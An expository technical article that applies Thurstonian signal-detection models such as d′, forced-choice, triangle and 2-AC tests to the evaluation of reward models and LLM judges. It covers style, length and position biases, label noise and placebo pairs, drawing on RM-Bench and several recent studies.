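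Two curves that are almost indistinguishable on pairs can differ by three points on best-of-four. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models (2017)* notes that the extension of Bradley-Terry to larger sets, called the Luce model, is equivalent to a Thurstone model with double-exponential noise. Under the Luce model, a good answer with odds of $o$ to 1 against each bad answer beats three bad answers with probability $o/(o+3)$. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's 69.97% on pairs in Zhou and Li's tests gives odds of 2.33, which predicts 43.7% on best-of-four. The normal model's prediction of 46.9% is closer to the observed 49.16%.

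### Triangle tests without copies

The 2-AFC and 4-AFC curves suit ordinary benchmarks, but a triangle test would need more thought. If an evaluator gives a reward model two exact copies of one answer and a different answer, the scores might be 2.10, 2.10 and 2.11. The reward model would identify the odd one out on every such trial unless all three scores were equal. This would be true even if the two answers were equally good, so the test would not measure sensitivity to quality.

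The "same" samples therefore have to be different answers of equal quality. Speech researchers do something similar with the ABX test, a relative of the duo-trio test. *fastabx (2025)* is a software library for this test, which measures how well a system separates two speech sounds. The test takes two recordings of one sound and one of the other, and checks whether the system represents the matching recordings as more similar. The recordings can come from different speakers, so the system has to respond to the sound despite the change of voice.

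We could run this test on a reward model by having it score two good answers and one bad one. But if we already know which answers are good, looking only for the score farthest from the others wastes information. At δ = 1, the score farthest from the others belongs to the bad answer only 42% of the time, while the lowest score belongs to it 63% of the time.

The triangle test is more useful when nobody knows what has changed. A developer who compresses a language model to make it cheaper to run may want to know whether users will notice. The answers might become blunter, more repetitive or slightly less accurate. A reward model whose scores don't depend on the quality that changed would score both versions the same. Human labellers could instead read two answers from the original model and one from the compressed model, all to the same prompt, and pick the odd one out.

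The developer should newly generate all three answers, since readers can spot exact copies by comparing them word for word. The noise then includes both the variation among one model's answers and the labellers' inconsistency. If the models differ by one unit of that noise in a single quality, about 198 independent trials would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An LLM judge could take the same test, with the answers in random order to guard against position effects. The developer would need a similarity test, with a limit chosen in advance, to conclude that the change is too small to notice.

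### What an average hides

Any of these tests can combine pairs of very different difficulty. Suppose half the pairs in a benchmark have δ = 0 and half have δ = 3. The reward model gets 50% of the first half right and 98.3% of the second, or 74.2% overall. That converts to a d′ of 0.92, although the average δ is 1.5.

The 2-AFC curve flattens as δ rises, so the accuracy gained on very easy pairs doesn't make up for the accuracy lost on hard ones. Pooled margins give only a slightly better estimate. In units of the noise in one score, their mean is 1.5 and their variance is 4.25, of which 2 comes from the noise and 2.25 from the difference between the two halves. The formula therefore gives √2 × 1.5/√4.25, or 1.03.

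A reward model with δ = 1 on every pair would score 76.0%, close to the mixed case's 74.2%. But it would get 24% of the easy half wrong instead of 1.7%, and it would score well above chance on the hard half. A developer choosing between the two would need to know which kind of pair matters more.

Pooling also affects predictions about best-of-four. If half the best-of-four items have δ = 0 and half have δ = 3, accuracy is about 60%. The 4-AFC curve predicts 52% or 53% from the pooled d′ of 0.92, while the know-or-guess formula gives 61%. A milder mix of easy and hard items could explain why Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored slightly above the prediction from its d′.

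Unequal spread in the scores could produce the same result. Suppose pairwise accuracy is 76%, but the scores of good answers have 1.75 times the standard deviation of the scores of bad ones. Best-of-four accuracy would then be about 62%, compared with 55% if the spreads were equal. If the bad answers' scores had the larger standard deviation instead, by the same factor, it would be about 49%, because three bad answers with more variable scores are more likely to include one with a very high score. We can't determine from the two overall percentages whether difficulty or spread is responsible.

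### Confidence ratings and forced choice disagree

Unequal spread is a realistic concern. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave thousands of factual questions to three language models and used the average log-probability that each model assigned to the words of its own answer as a confidence rating. For a series of confidence thresholds, Cacioli found the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that were above each threshold, and applied Φ⁻¹ to both. If the confidence ratings are normally distributed for both kinds of answer, the resulting points form a line whose slope is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by that for correct ones.

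The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, which suggests that confidence varied more among correct answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the slope in the main condition was 0.57, equivalent to the ratio of 1.75 used above. However, the normal model fits poorly. Cacioli also estimated the ratio by fitting the two curves directly and got 1.17 for Llama-3-8B-Base, which would mean that wrong answers varied more.

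The same models then took a 4-AFC test on 2,000 questions, choosing between the correct answer and three wrong ones matched for subject and length. The table compares Cacioli's results. The first column of d′ values uses $d_a$, a version of d′ for curves with unequal spread, and the second applies the 2-AFC formula to Cacioli's AUC values.

| Model | $d_a$ from confidence | d′ from AUC | 4-AFC accuracy | d′ from 4-AFC |
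|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 1.06 | 97.5% | 3.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.97 | 0.80 | 94.5% | 2.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.45 | 1.38 | 80.4% | 1.91 |

Cacioli reports an average gap of 1.9 between the two methods across subject areas, although the overall figures in the table differ by 1.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The first two columns should match if the curves are normal, but for Mistral they are far apart. Cacioli warns that the Mistral estimate depends on how the analysis groups the confidence ratings, and a different grouping lowers it to about 1.5.

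This result is weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that d′ does not depend on the test, because the two tests used different stimuli. Frijters gave people the same smells in both tasks. In Cacioli's study, the wrong answers in the confidence task were the models' own mistakes, which were probable enough under the models to be generated. When Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of correct answers with those of such mistakes, $d_a$ was about zero. With randomly chosen wrong answers, it was between 1.7 and 3.4. The confidence task also compared answers across questions, so differences between questions added noise that the forced choice largely avoided.

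Two further problems affect the size of the gap. The automatic marking missed about 30% of the correct answers, which lowered the confidence estimates, and two of the models were so close to 100% on the 4-AFC test that small changes in accuracy would have changed d′ a lot. The study is still a useful warning for reward model benchmarks, because d′ depends on the set of good and bad answers as well as the reward model, and different bad answers can give a very different d′.

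### Judges that toss a coin

The know-or-guess model may be more realistic for LLM judges than for tasters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, note that language models often refuse to choose between two options or state that they are picking at random. They asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set. To describe the choices, they used a formula with an explicit coin toss:

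$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

With probability α, the model guesses between the two items with equal chances. Otherwise it follows Bradley-Terry, where θ is an item's score. This formula allows for randomness in both the guesses and the Bradley-Terry choices, whereas the know-or-guess model treats every choice that isn't a guess as certain.

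Coin tosses limit accuracy however large the difference is, to 90% if α = 0.2. They also lower the measured d′, and the reduction is greater when the true d′ is larger. A judge that tosses a coin on 20% of trials and otherwise has a d′ of 1 would have a measured d′ of 0.78, while a true d′ of 3 would fall to 1.71. An evaluator could check for coin tosses by including some very easy pairs and seeing whether accuracy levels off below 100%.

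Chawla and colleagues do not report the fitted values of α, so their results don't show how often judges choose at random. Their main evidence concerns a different problem, inconsistency between choices. If a judge has a single ranking of the items and the noise is the same for all of them, and it prefers A to B and B to C at least half the time, it should prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers either A to B or B to C. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed. The excess varied widely and was close to zero for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

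Unequal noise could explain some violations. In Thurstone's general formula, suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time because impressions of A vary so much. However, no single ranking with independent normal noise can produce a full circle of preferences, no matter how much the noise varies between items. GPT-OSS 20B produced such a circle when it had to choose which person a runaway car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

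Chawla and colleagues explain the circles by supposing that a model switches between several rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the main one. Several rankings generally predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with or without coin tosses, and the gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. Some models needed only one ranking on some tasks, as Gemma 4 31B did on city populations.

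A reward model with one fixed score per answer cannot produce such circles, because its scores put the answers to a prompt in a single order. An LLM judge that compares answers in pairs can produce them, so its pooled d′ may average over several conflicting rankings as well as over easy and hard pairs. Repeated comparisons of the same answers would help to distinguish random guessing from switching between rankings. A judge that guesses at random on a pair should split its verdicts about evenly, regardless of its verdicts on other pairs, whereas one that switches between rankings should show consistent patterns across pairs that share an answer.

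## Modelling accuracy by size of difference, style and position

Some of the variation hidden in a benchmark average comes from features that an evaluator can measure. The better answer in a pair may be better by a large or small margin. It may also be longer than the other answer, have more formatting, or come first in an LLM judge's prompt. The evaluator can estimate how much each of these features changes d′ instead of averaging over them.

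### A regression on the d′ scale

Linear regression predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of features. A verdict is either right or wrong, so a generalized linear model adds a curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability. *Thurstonian models for sensory discrimination tests as generalized linear models* (Brockhoff and Christensen, 2010) showed that the psychometric functions of the 2-AFC, 3-AFC, triangle and duo-trio tests can serve as this curve. The weighted sum is then δ, and the estimates and their standard errors are in units of d′. Castura and colleagues also recommend such models for estimating the effects of other measured features.

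For reward models the natural curve is the 2-AFC one. If each feature is the value for the better answer minus the value for the worse one, the model for pair $i$ is

$$P(\text{correct}_i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \delta_i = \beta_q\,g_i + \beta_\ell\,\ell_i + \beta_s\,s_i + \beta_p\,x_i.$$

Here $g$ is the gap in quality, $\ell$ the difference in length and $s$ the difference in formatting. The last term applies only to LLM judges that see both answers at once, with $x = 1$ if the better answer comes first and $x = -1$ if it comes second. Standard software can fit this model as a probit regression, and multiplying the coefficients by √2 gives d′.

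Suppose a pair has a quality effect of 1, and each doubling of an answer's length adds 0.5. The reward model picks the better answer 76% of the time when the two answers are equally long, 86% when the better one is twice as long, and 64% when it is half as long. If the benchmark has no measure of the quality gap, the evaluator can set $g$ to 1 for every pair. $\beta_q$ is then an average quality effect.

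The formula has to allow a negative δ, because a reward model that strongly favours length can score the worse answer higher most of the time. Linander allows this in a model for paired comparisons of a control product with several test products, where neither choice counts as correct. A triangle test would not work, because the probability of a correct response is the same for δ and −δ.

The analysis also needs to account for what comparisons with the same prompt have in common. A benchmark analyst could let δ vary by prompt around its average, as Linander, Christensen and colleagues (2019) let it vary by assessor in *Individual differences in replicated multi-product experiments with Thurstonian mixed models*.

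### The closest pairs

Speech researchers have data on how accuracy depends on the quality gap, because listeners rate recordings on a numerical scale. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (*From Scores to Preferences*, 2025) combined six collections of rated recordings, including synthetic voices, singing and noisy speech. They paired recordings within each collection and labelled the one with the higher average rating as better. Their best reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, was right on 80.0% of 9,240 test pairs, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.19.

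They then sorted the pairs by the difference in average rating and divided them into groups of equal size. Errors became much rarer as the difference grew, but even the best model was wrong on at least 40% of the closest pairs. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a d′ of 0.36, less than a third of the overall figure.

Cao and colleagues tried to improve a different kind of model, which writes a comparison before scoring, by rewarding it more in training for judging close pairs correctly. On a collection of noisy Mandarin speech, its accuracy rose more on pairs no more than half a rating point apart (from 57.4% to 60.7%) than on all pairs (from 78.1% to 80.4%), but the gains in d′ were nearly equal, at 0.12 and 0.11. On another collection, with a different training algorithm, d′ rose by 0.09 for close pairs and 0.04 for all pairs. Each test set had only 1,000 pairs, so these estimates are imprecise.

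### Reading off a threshold

An evaluator can use a fitted curve to find how large a quality gap the reward model needs to reach a given accuracy. On pairs, 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. If d′ rises by 0.8 for each rating point, the model needs a gap of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2 points, to reach that accuracy. At a gap of 0.3 points, it would be right only 57% of the time. A developer whose candidate answers usually differ by about 0.3 points could learn more from these figures than from an accuracy averaged over all gaps.

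*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a threshold as a physical distance. Zhang and Wang showed five AI models street photographs, named a place with each one, and asked whether the photographer had been within 150 metres of that place. They calculated d′ as Φ⁻¹ of the share of true claims a model accepted minus Φ⁻¹ of the share of false claims it accepted. They did this separately for false claims at different distances and looked for the nearest distance band in which d′ reached 1.

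| Model | d′ at 150–300 m | First band with d′ of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.68 | 300–700 m |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.32 | 700 m–1.5 km |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 3–6 km |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.24 | 3–6 km |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.22 | None up to 6 km |

Gemini's d′ in the 300–700 m band was 1.61. If d′ rises linearly between the midpoints of the two bands, Gemini reaches a d′ of 1 at about 320 metres. No model reached a d′ of 1 in the nearest band, which matters most to a delivery company checking whether a driver stopped at the right address.

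In this task, which uses one photograph and a yes-or-no question, a model with a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer would be right Φ(½), or 69%, of the time, not 76%. It would need a d′ of 1.35 to reach 75%.

The study also shows why bias needs its own term. Claude Opus 5 accepted 47% of true claims and 13% of false ones, while Gemini accepted 94% of true claims and 35% of false ones. If more than about two thirds of the claims were false, Opus would have the higher accuracy, even though Gemini had the higher d′ in every band.

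### Wrong labels and lapses

So far the curves have assumed that accuracy approaches 100% as the gap grows. Wrong labels prevent this. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, regardless of how hard the pair is, the measured accuracy is

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P,$$

where $P$ is the accuracy with perfect labels. It can't rise above $1-\varepsilon$. The table shows what happens to d′ if 5% of the labels are wrong and nobody allows for it.

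| True d′ | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 5% wrong labels | Apparent d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 73.4% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 87.9% | 1.66 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.5% | 2.14 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.30 |

The loss in accuracy is small for difficult pairs and large for easy ones, so the fitted line is too flat. Thresholds also rise; in this example, measured accuracy reaches 75% at a true d′ of 1.08 instead of 0.95.

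Lapses affect accuracy in the same way as wrong labels. A lapse is a trial on which the judge answers at random for reasons unrelated to the difference, perhaps because a person's attention wandered. If lapses occur on a share λ of trials, accuracy follows the coin-toss formula that Chawla and colleagues used for language models, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. This formula is identical to the one for wrong labels when λ = 2ε, so a benchmark with 5% wrong labels gives the same accuracies as a perfectly labelled one whose judge answers at random on 10% of pairs.

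Repeated runs can help to distinguish random choices from wrong labels, since only the random choices change between runs. An ordinary reward model gives the same scores every time, so an accuracy ceiling below 100% must come from wrong labels or consistent mistakes by the model. Adding λ to the regression protects the other estimates in either case, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone has to reread the easy pairs that the reward model got wrong.

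Psychologists commonly report lapse rates alongside sensitivity, as Zhang (2025) notes in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*. Zhang proposes an economic model in which people choose how much effort to spend on telling similar cases apart. Higher stakes make their response curves steeper and bring the ends closer to 0 and 1. If human labellers behave like this, careless labelling would affect the slope as well as the ceiling.

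Labels are more likely to be wrong when the answers are close. Suppose eight listeners rate each of two recordings, and the ratings of each recording have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.4 points. If the averages differ by 0.1 points, and all true differences were equally likely beforehand, the higher-rated recording is really better with probability Φ(0.1/0.4), or 60%. A perfect reward model would therefore disagree with 40% of such labels.

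That is the error rate of the best speech model on the closest pairs. Cao and colleagues removed recordings with unreliable ratings, and the numbers in this example are made up, so unreliable labels may explain less of the real error rate than they do here. But a high error rate on close pairs can't by itself show that a reward model is insensitive. The evaluator also needs to know how often a second group of listeners would reverse the labels.

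Some evaluators look for wrong labels directly. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked about 1,200 Chinese preference pairs with several strong LLM judges and human reviewers, then marked the obvious errors. The human review matters because discarding every label that LLM judges disputed would make the benchmark easier for similar judges.

### Better answers in plainer styles

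*RM-Bench* gives an example of a small quality difference next to a large style difference. A reward model gives a score of 4.48 to an answer that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66.

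The benchmark measures these two influences by varying them separately. Its builders obtained most of the right and wrong answers from the same language model, GPT-4o, so that the source would not reveal which answer was better. For Math and Code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. For Chat, they had the model insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each detailed, formatted answer as plain text, and then summarise that text into a concise version. The table shows how they group the nine comparisons for each prompt.

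| Better answer | Against concise | Against detailed | Against detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In Easy pairs, the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in Hard pairs the worse answer does. In Normal pairs, the styles match only approximately. In Chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so a preference for length still slightly favours the wrong answer.

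Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score when the benchmark came out in 2024, but it scored only 46.6% on Hard pairs and 28.4% on Hard pairs in Math. With 529 Math prompts, 28.4% is too far below 50% to be due to chance. Correcting it for guessing gives −0.43, which is impossible as the proportion of pairs the model judged without guessing. The corresponding d′ of −0.81, however, means that the style of the wrong answers raises their scores by more than their errors lower them.

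### Separating quality from style

Suppose a reward model gets 90% of Easy pairs and 50% of Hard pairs right. Let $q$ be the effect of quality on d′ and $s$ the effect of style. Style helps on Easy pairs and hurts on Hard ones, so

$$q + s = \sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.90) = 1.81, \qquad q - s = \sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.50) = 0.$$

Both effects are therefore about 0.91. The reward model gets half of the Hard pairs right because these two effects cancel out, not because it is guessing. On Normal pairs only quality has an effect, so the predicted accuracy is Φ(0.91/√2), or 74%.

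RM-Bench reports Normal accuracy separately, so this kind of prediction can be checked against published scores. The next table shows this check for four models from the original results.

| Model | Easy / Hard | Quality effect | Style effect | Predicted Normal | Actual Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% / 46.6% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 71.6% | 74.7% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% / 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 69.7% | 71.4% |
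| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% / 34.5% | 0.65 | 1.22 | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5% / 69.4% | 0.49 | −0.22 | 63.6% | 67.6% |

The Qwen2-based model has the best "Easy" score of the four because it has the strongest preference for elaborate style. SOLAR has a slight preference for plain answers, so it does better on "Hard" pairs than on "Easy" ones.

Across all 20 models in the benchmark's main results, the predicted Normal accuracy is too low by 2.7 percentage points on average. Averaging the Easy and Hard accuracies instead gives a prediction that is 5.2 points too low. Adding effects on the d′ scale therefore removes about half of the error, but the prediction is still too low for every model, by between 1.0 and 4.6 points.

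One likely reason is that the effect of style varies between prompts. If $q$ is 0.8 for every prompt but $s$ is 0 for half of them and 2 for the other half, the same calculation predicts 67% accuracy on Normal pairs, when the true figure would be 71%. Easy and Hard pairs also mix small style differences (detailed against markdown) with larger ones (concise against markdown), but in a similar calculation this accounts for only about half a percentage point.

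The noise could also be smaller on Normal pairs. Two answers in the same style may share quirks that raise or lower both scores, and these effects cancel out in the margin. For the Skywork model, a 14% smaller standard deviation of the margins would explain the whole discrepancy.

A regression on all nine combinations would separate some of these explanations. It could give each style its own effect, so that δ = $q + s_{\text{concise}} - s_{\text{detailed}}$ when the better answer is concise and the worse one is detailed. This would also partly separate the effect of length from that of formatting, because the detailed plain and markdown versions have the same content. The concise versions are harder to interpret because they are summaries, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher may be responding to useful detail as well as length.

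The balanced design makes it possible to estimate $q$ and $s$ separately. If the better answer were always longer, as on Easy pairs, the data would determine only $q + s$. In ordinary benchmarks, better answers often tend to be longer, and the stronger this tendency is, the less certain the estimates of the two effects become.

### Reducing the style effect

Reward models can learn from their training data to prefer longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that people chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on this mildly imbalanced data developed a strong link between length and score.

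Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to weaken the preference for style without collecting new data. They estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on the three RM-Bench splits, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model. The table gives averages over five training runs for two versions of the method, one using the three splits as targets and the other using each split within five subject areas.

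| Training | Easy / Normal / Hard | Average | Quality effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% / 70.6% / 42.4% | 66.9% | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Three targets | 73.6% / 69.1% / 56.6% | 66.4% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% / 71.2% / 52.6% | 68.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Average accuracy barely changes in the three-target version, but the style effect falls by about two thirds. The quality effect calculated from Easy and Hard pairs also falls, although Normal accuracy drops by only 1.5 points. The fifteen-target version removes less of the style effect and leaves the quality effect intact.

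The method used RM-Bench results to choose the weights, so some improvement on RM-Bench was to be expected. On RewardBench 2, a more independent check, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 points with fifteen, even though the fifteen-target version looks better on RM-Bench.

Removing a reward model's preference for style does not make it sensitive to quality. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep length from affecting the correctness score. But its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in Safety, and overlapped heavily in Math and Code.

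The best reward models no longer score below 50% on Hard pairs. Jia and colleagues list an RM-Bench average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 93.0% for their own LLM judge. If these are the usual averages of the three splits, Hard accuracy must be at least 78%, even if accuracy on the other two is perfect. Style could still have a substantial effect in such models, but we can't tell from the average alone.

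### Position and family resemblance in LLM judges

Position is easier to study than style, because an evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders. Suppose a judge has a quality effect of 1 and a position effect of 2 in favour of whichever answer comes first. It is right 98% of the time when the better answer comes first (δ = 3) and 24% of the time when it comes second (δ = −1). With random ordering, its accuracy is 61%, which converts to a d′ of only 0.40. Random ordering stops position from favouring either answer on average, but position still lowers accuracy. Calculating d′ separately for each order and averaging the results recovers the quality effect of 1.

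Jia and colleagues use a stricter procedure, in which the judge compares each pair in both orders and they accept a preference only if the two verdicts agree. Otherwise they record "Same". The judge in the example would give conflicting verdicts on about 75% of pairs if the noise in its two runs were independent. "Same" would then often reflect a strong position bias, even though the judge can tell the answers apart. The procedure also lowers the chance level to a quarter, because a judge that guessed at random would have to be right in both orders.

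Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate several biases together. They start from the Bradley-Terry formula and give the probability that judge $r$ prefers model A's answer to model B's as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma+\lambda_{A,r}-\lambda_{B,r}\bigr),$$

where σ is the logistic curve. The θ terms are the models' abilities, γ is the effect of position, and λ is the judge's affinity for a model, which can include favouring models from its own developer. In their main analysis they added a term for answer length and let the effect of position vary between judges. They fitted this to comparisons and ratings from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with several turns.

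The next table converts their estimates into the share of choices that would favour an answer if nothing else differed, and into d′.

| Bias | Estimate | Share of choices | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the second answer | 0.165 | 54% | 0.15 |
| Towards an answer one standard deviation longer | 0.163 | 54% | 0.14 |
| Towards a model from the judge's own family | 0.411 | 60% | 0.36 |

The evidence is clearest for the length effect, which has a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. For position, Katoch and colleagues report an estimate of −0.165 with an interval from −0.253 to +0.076, which would include zero. The plus sign is probably a mistake, because the estimate is at the middle of the interval only if the upper limit is −0.076. The position effect varied considerably between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.337, so some judges may favour the first answer.

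Even a modest position effect can distort a ranking if the models don't appear equally often in each position. In the MT-Bench data, Claude-v1 appeared second much more often than first, while LLaMA-13B mostly appeared first. Katoch and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.80 between the rankings with and without their corrections, so about one in ten pairs of models changed order. More comparisons with the same imbalance would make the uncorrected ranking more precise but not more accurate.

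The family effect is the largest of the three but the least well supported. Katoch and colleagues give no interval for it. They describe the data as judgments by GPT-4, and with a single judge, affinity cannot be separated from ability. Adding 0.4 to the ability of every model in GPT-4's family and subtracting 0.4 from GPT-4's affinity for them would leave every predicted probability the same. The corrections are also puzzling, because models from the judge's own family moved up the most, although removing favouritism should by itself move them down.

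Benchmarks with independently checked labels can avoid this problem. An evaluator could compare the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer came from its own model family with its accuracy on pairs where the worse answer did, provided the quality gaps are similar. The calculation is the same as for Easy and Hard pairs. If the judge is right on 80% of the first kind and 70% of the second, d′ is 1.19 and 0.74 respectively, which gives a quality effect of 0.97 and a family effect of 0.22.

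## Pairs with no true difference

Suppose a taster gets two cups from the same jug and has to say which is sweeter. The experimenter can't tell from the answer whether the taster imagined a difference or picked a cup at random. Ordinary reward model benchmarks don't reveal false differences either, because almost every item contains an answer labelled better. Accuracy therefore measures how often a reward model finds a real difference, but not how often it gives different scores to two equally good answers.

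False differences can harm training. If a reward model scores "red" two points above "green" as an answer to "Name a color of the rainbow", reinforcement learning will push the language model towards "red", although users gain nothing. Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. Common training algorithms compare each score with a baseline, so the language model can learn from any gap between scores, whatever its cause.

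### Allowing "no difference" as an answer

The 2-AC test (short for two-alternative choice) is a 2-AFC test with a third possible answer, "no difference". Its Thurstonian model needs one more parameter, a threshold τ. The taster answers "no difference" when the two impressions are less than τ apart and otherwise names the stronger one. The difference between the impressions, B minus A, has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of √2, so the three probabilities are

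$$P(\text{A}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\tau-\delta}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad P(\text{B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\tau}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad P(\text{no difference}) = 1 - P(\text{A}) - P(\text{B}).$$

With δ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the taster picks A 14.4% of the time, picks B 63.8% of the time, and says "no difference" the remaining 21.7%. With τ = 0, the taster never says "no difference" and correctly picks B 76% of the time, as in a 2-AFC test.

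Analysts reverse the calculation to estimate τ and δ from the shares of answers. An example in the R companion to the main paper on this model (Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, 2023) has two answers for A, two for "no difference" and six for B. The share for A is 0.2, and the combined share for A and "no difference" is 0.4. Applying √2 Φ⁻¹ to each share gives −1.19 and −0.36, which estimate −τ − δ and τ − δ. Half the distance between these values gives an estimate of 0.42 for τ, and their average with its sign reversed gives 0.77 for δ. With only ten answers, the estimate of δ is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 1.86.

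*Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, 2012) shows that the model is closely related to a cumulative probit regression, which general statistical software can fit. An LLM judge that can declare a tie is taking a 2-AC test, so an evaluator could add terms for length or position to this regression, much as for forced choices.

Simpler ways of handling ties distort d′. Suppose again that δ = 1 and τ = 0.5. An evaluator who discards the ties gets 81.5% correct, which the 2-AFC formula converts to a d′ of 1.27. Splitting the ties evenly gives 74.7% and a d′ of 0.94. Fitting τ removes both errors. The tie option also adds information, so with 100 trials the variance of d′ would be about 0.031, compared with 0.038 for a forced choice.

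If the model is right, adding the third answer should leave d′ unchanged. *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models using both a model system* (2004) tested this with salt solutions and found an average d′ of 1.66 in the 2-AFC test and 1.54 in the 2-AC test (p = 0.46). A second experiment used sparkling water with three levels of carbonation. The d′ values from the two tests were 1.7 and 1.7 for the first pair, 0.8 and 0.7 for the second, and 1.2 and 1.0 for the third, again with no significant differences between the tests.

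These results support the model. However, only a similarity test could show that the values are practically equal, and the 2-AC value was never the higher of the two. A small shortfall could be explained by a taster's threshold that varied from trial to trial, because this adds noise to the answers. If τ had a standard deviation of 0.5, a d′ of 1.66 would be estimated at about 1.57.

### Two cups from the same jug

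The 2-AC test estimates the threshold from pairs that may really differ. A placebo pair, which consists of two identical samples, directly measures how often people report a difference where none exists. Under the model, this happens with probability 2Φ(−τ/√2), or 72% of the time if τ = 0.5. These reports can be honest, because two sips of the same lemonade really do taste slightly different. A taster could lower the rate to 20% with a threshold of 1.81, but would then miss many more real differences. At δ = 1, this taster would name the sweeter lemonade only 28% of the time and say "no difference" 69% of the time.

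*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs* reports that a majority of consumers stated a preference between identical samples, and attributes this to hidden demands of the test, which lead people to think they ought to have a preference. Asking consumers how much they liked each sample, instead of which they preferred, reduced false preferences, but usually only slightly.

Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe two uses for placebo answers. An analyst can use them as the baseline for a significance test, instead of assuming that people without a preference split evenly. Or the analyst can remove the people who reported a preference on the placebo pair. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* reports that removal often leaves only 20–35% of the sample. That study used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the pressure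 to report a preference, and kept 80–90%. So the threshold seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter asks the question, and a τ from one protocol may not hold in another.

*A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) uses a single model to estimate d′ and τ from test pairs and placebo pairs together, which helps to separate a real preference from a habit of reporting one.

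Placebo pairs can also reveal preferences that cancel out. Suppose that 40% of people report no preference between identical lemonades, and 30% prefer each sample. The company then compares its old recipe with a new one, and 45% prefer each recipe and 10% report no preference. The d′ for preference is zero in both cases, but the drop from 40% to 10% suggests that the recipes differ and that people disagree about which is better. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) discuss this use of placebo results, which they call an identicality norm, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*. They found that an earlier test gave too many false positives unless the norm came from a very large sample, and they identified two tests that work at ordinary sample sizes.

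### Specificity for reward models

A placebo pair for a reward model, like the matching samples in a triangle test, has to consist of different answers that are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore assume that the answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality classes, with no difference in value within a class. Write $u$ for an answer's class, $r$ for its score and ε for a tolerance, below which a gap in scores counts as a tie. They define two measures:

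$$D(\varepsilon) = P\bigl(r_a > r_b + \varepsilon \mid u_a > u_b\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon) = P\bigl(|r_a - r_b| \le \varepsilon \mid u_a = u_b\bigr).$$

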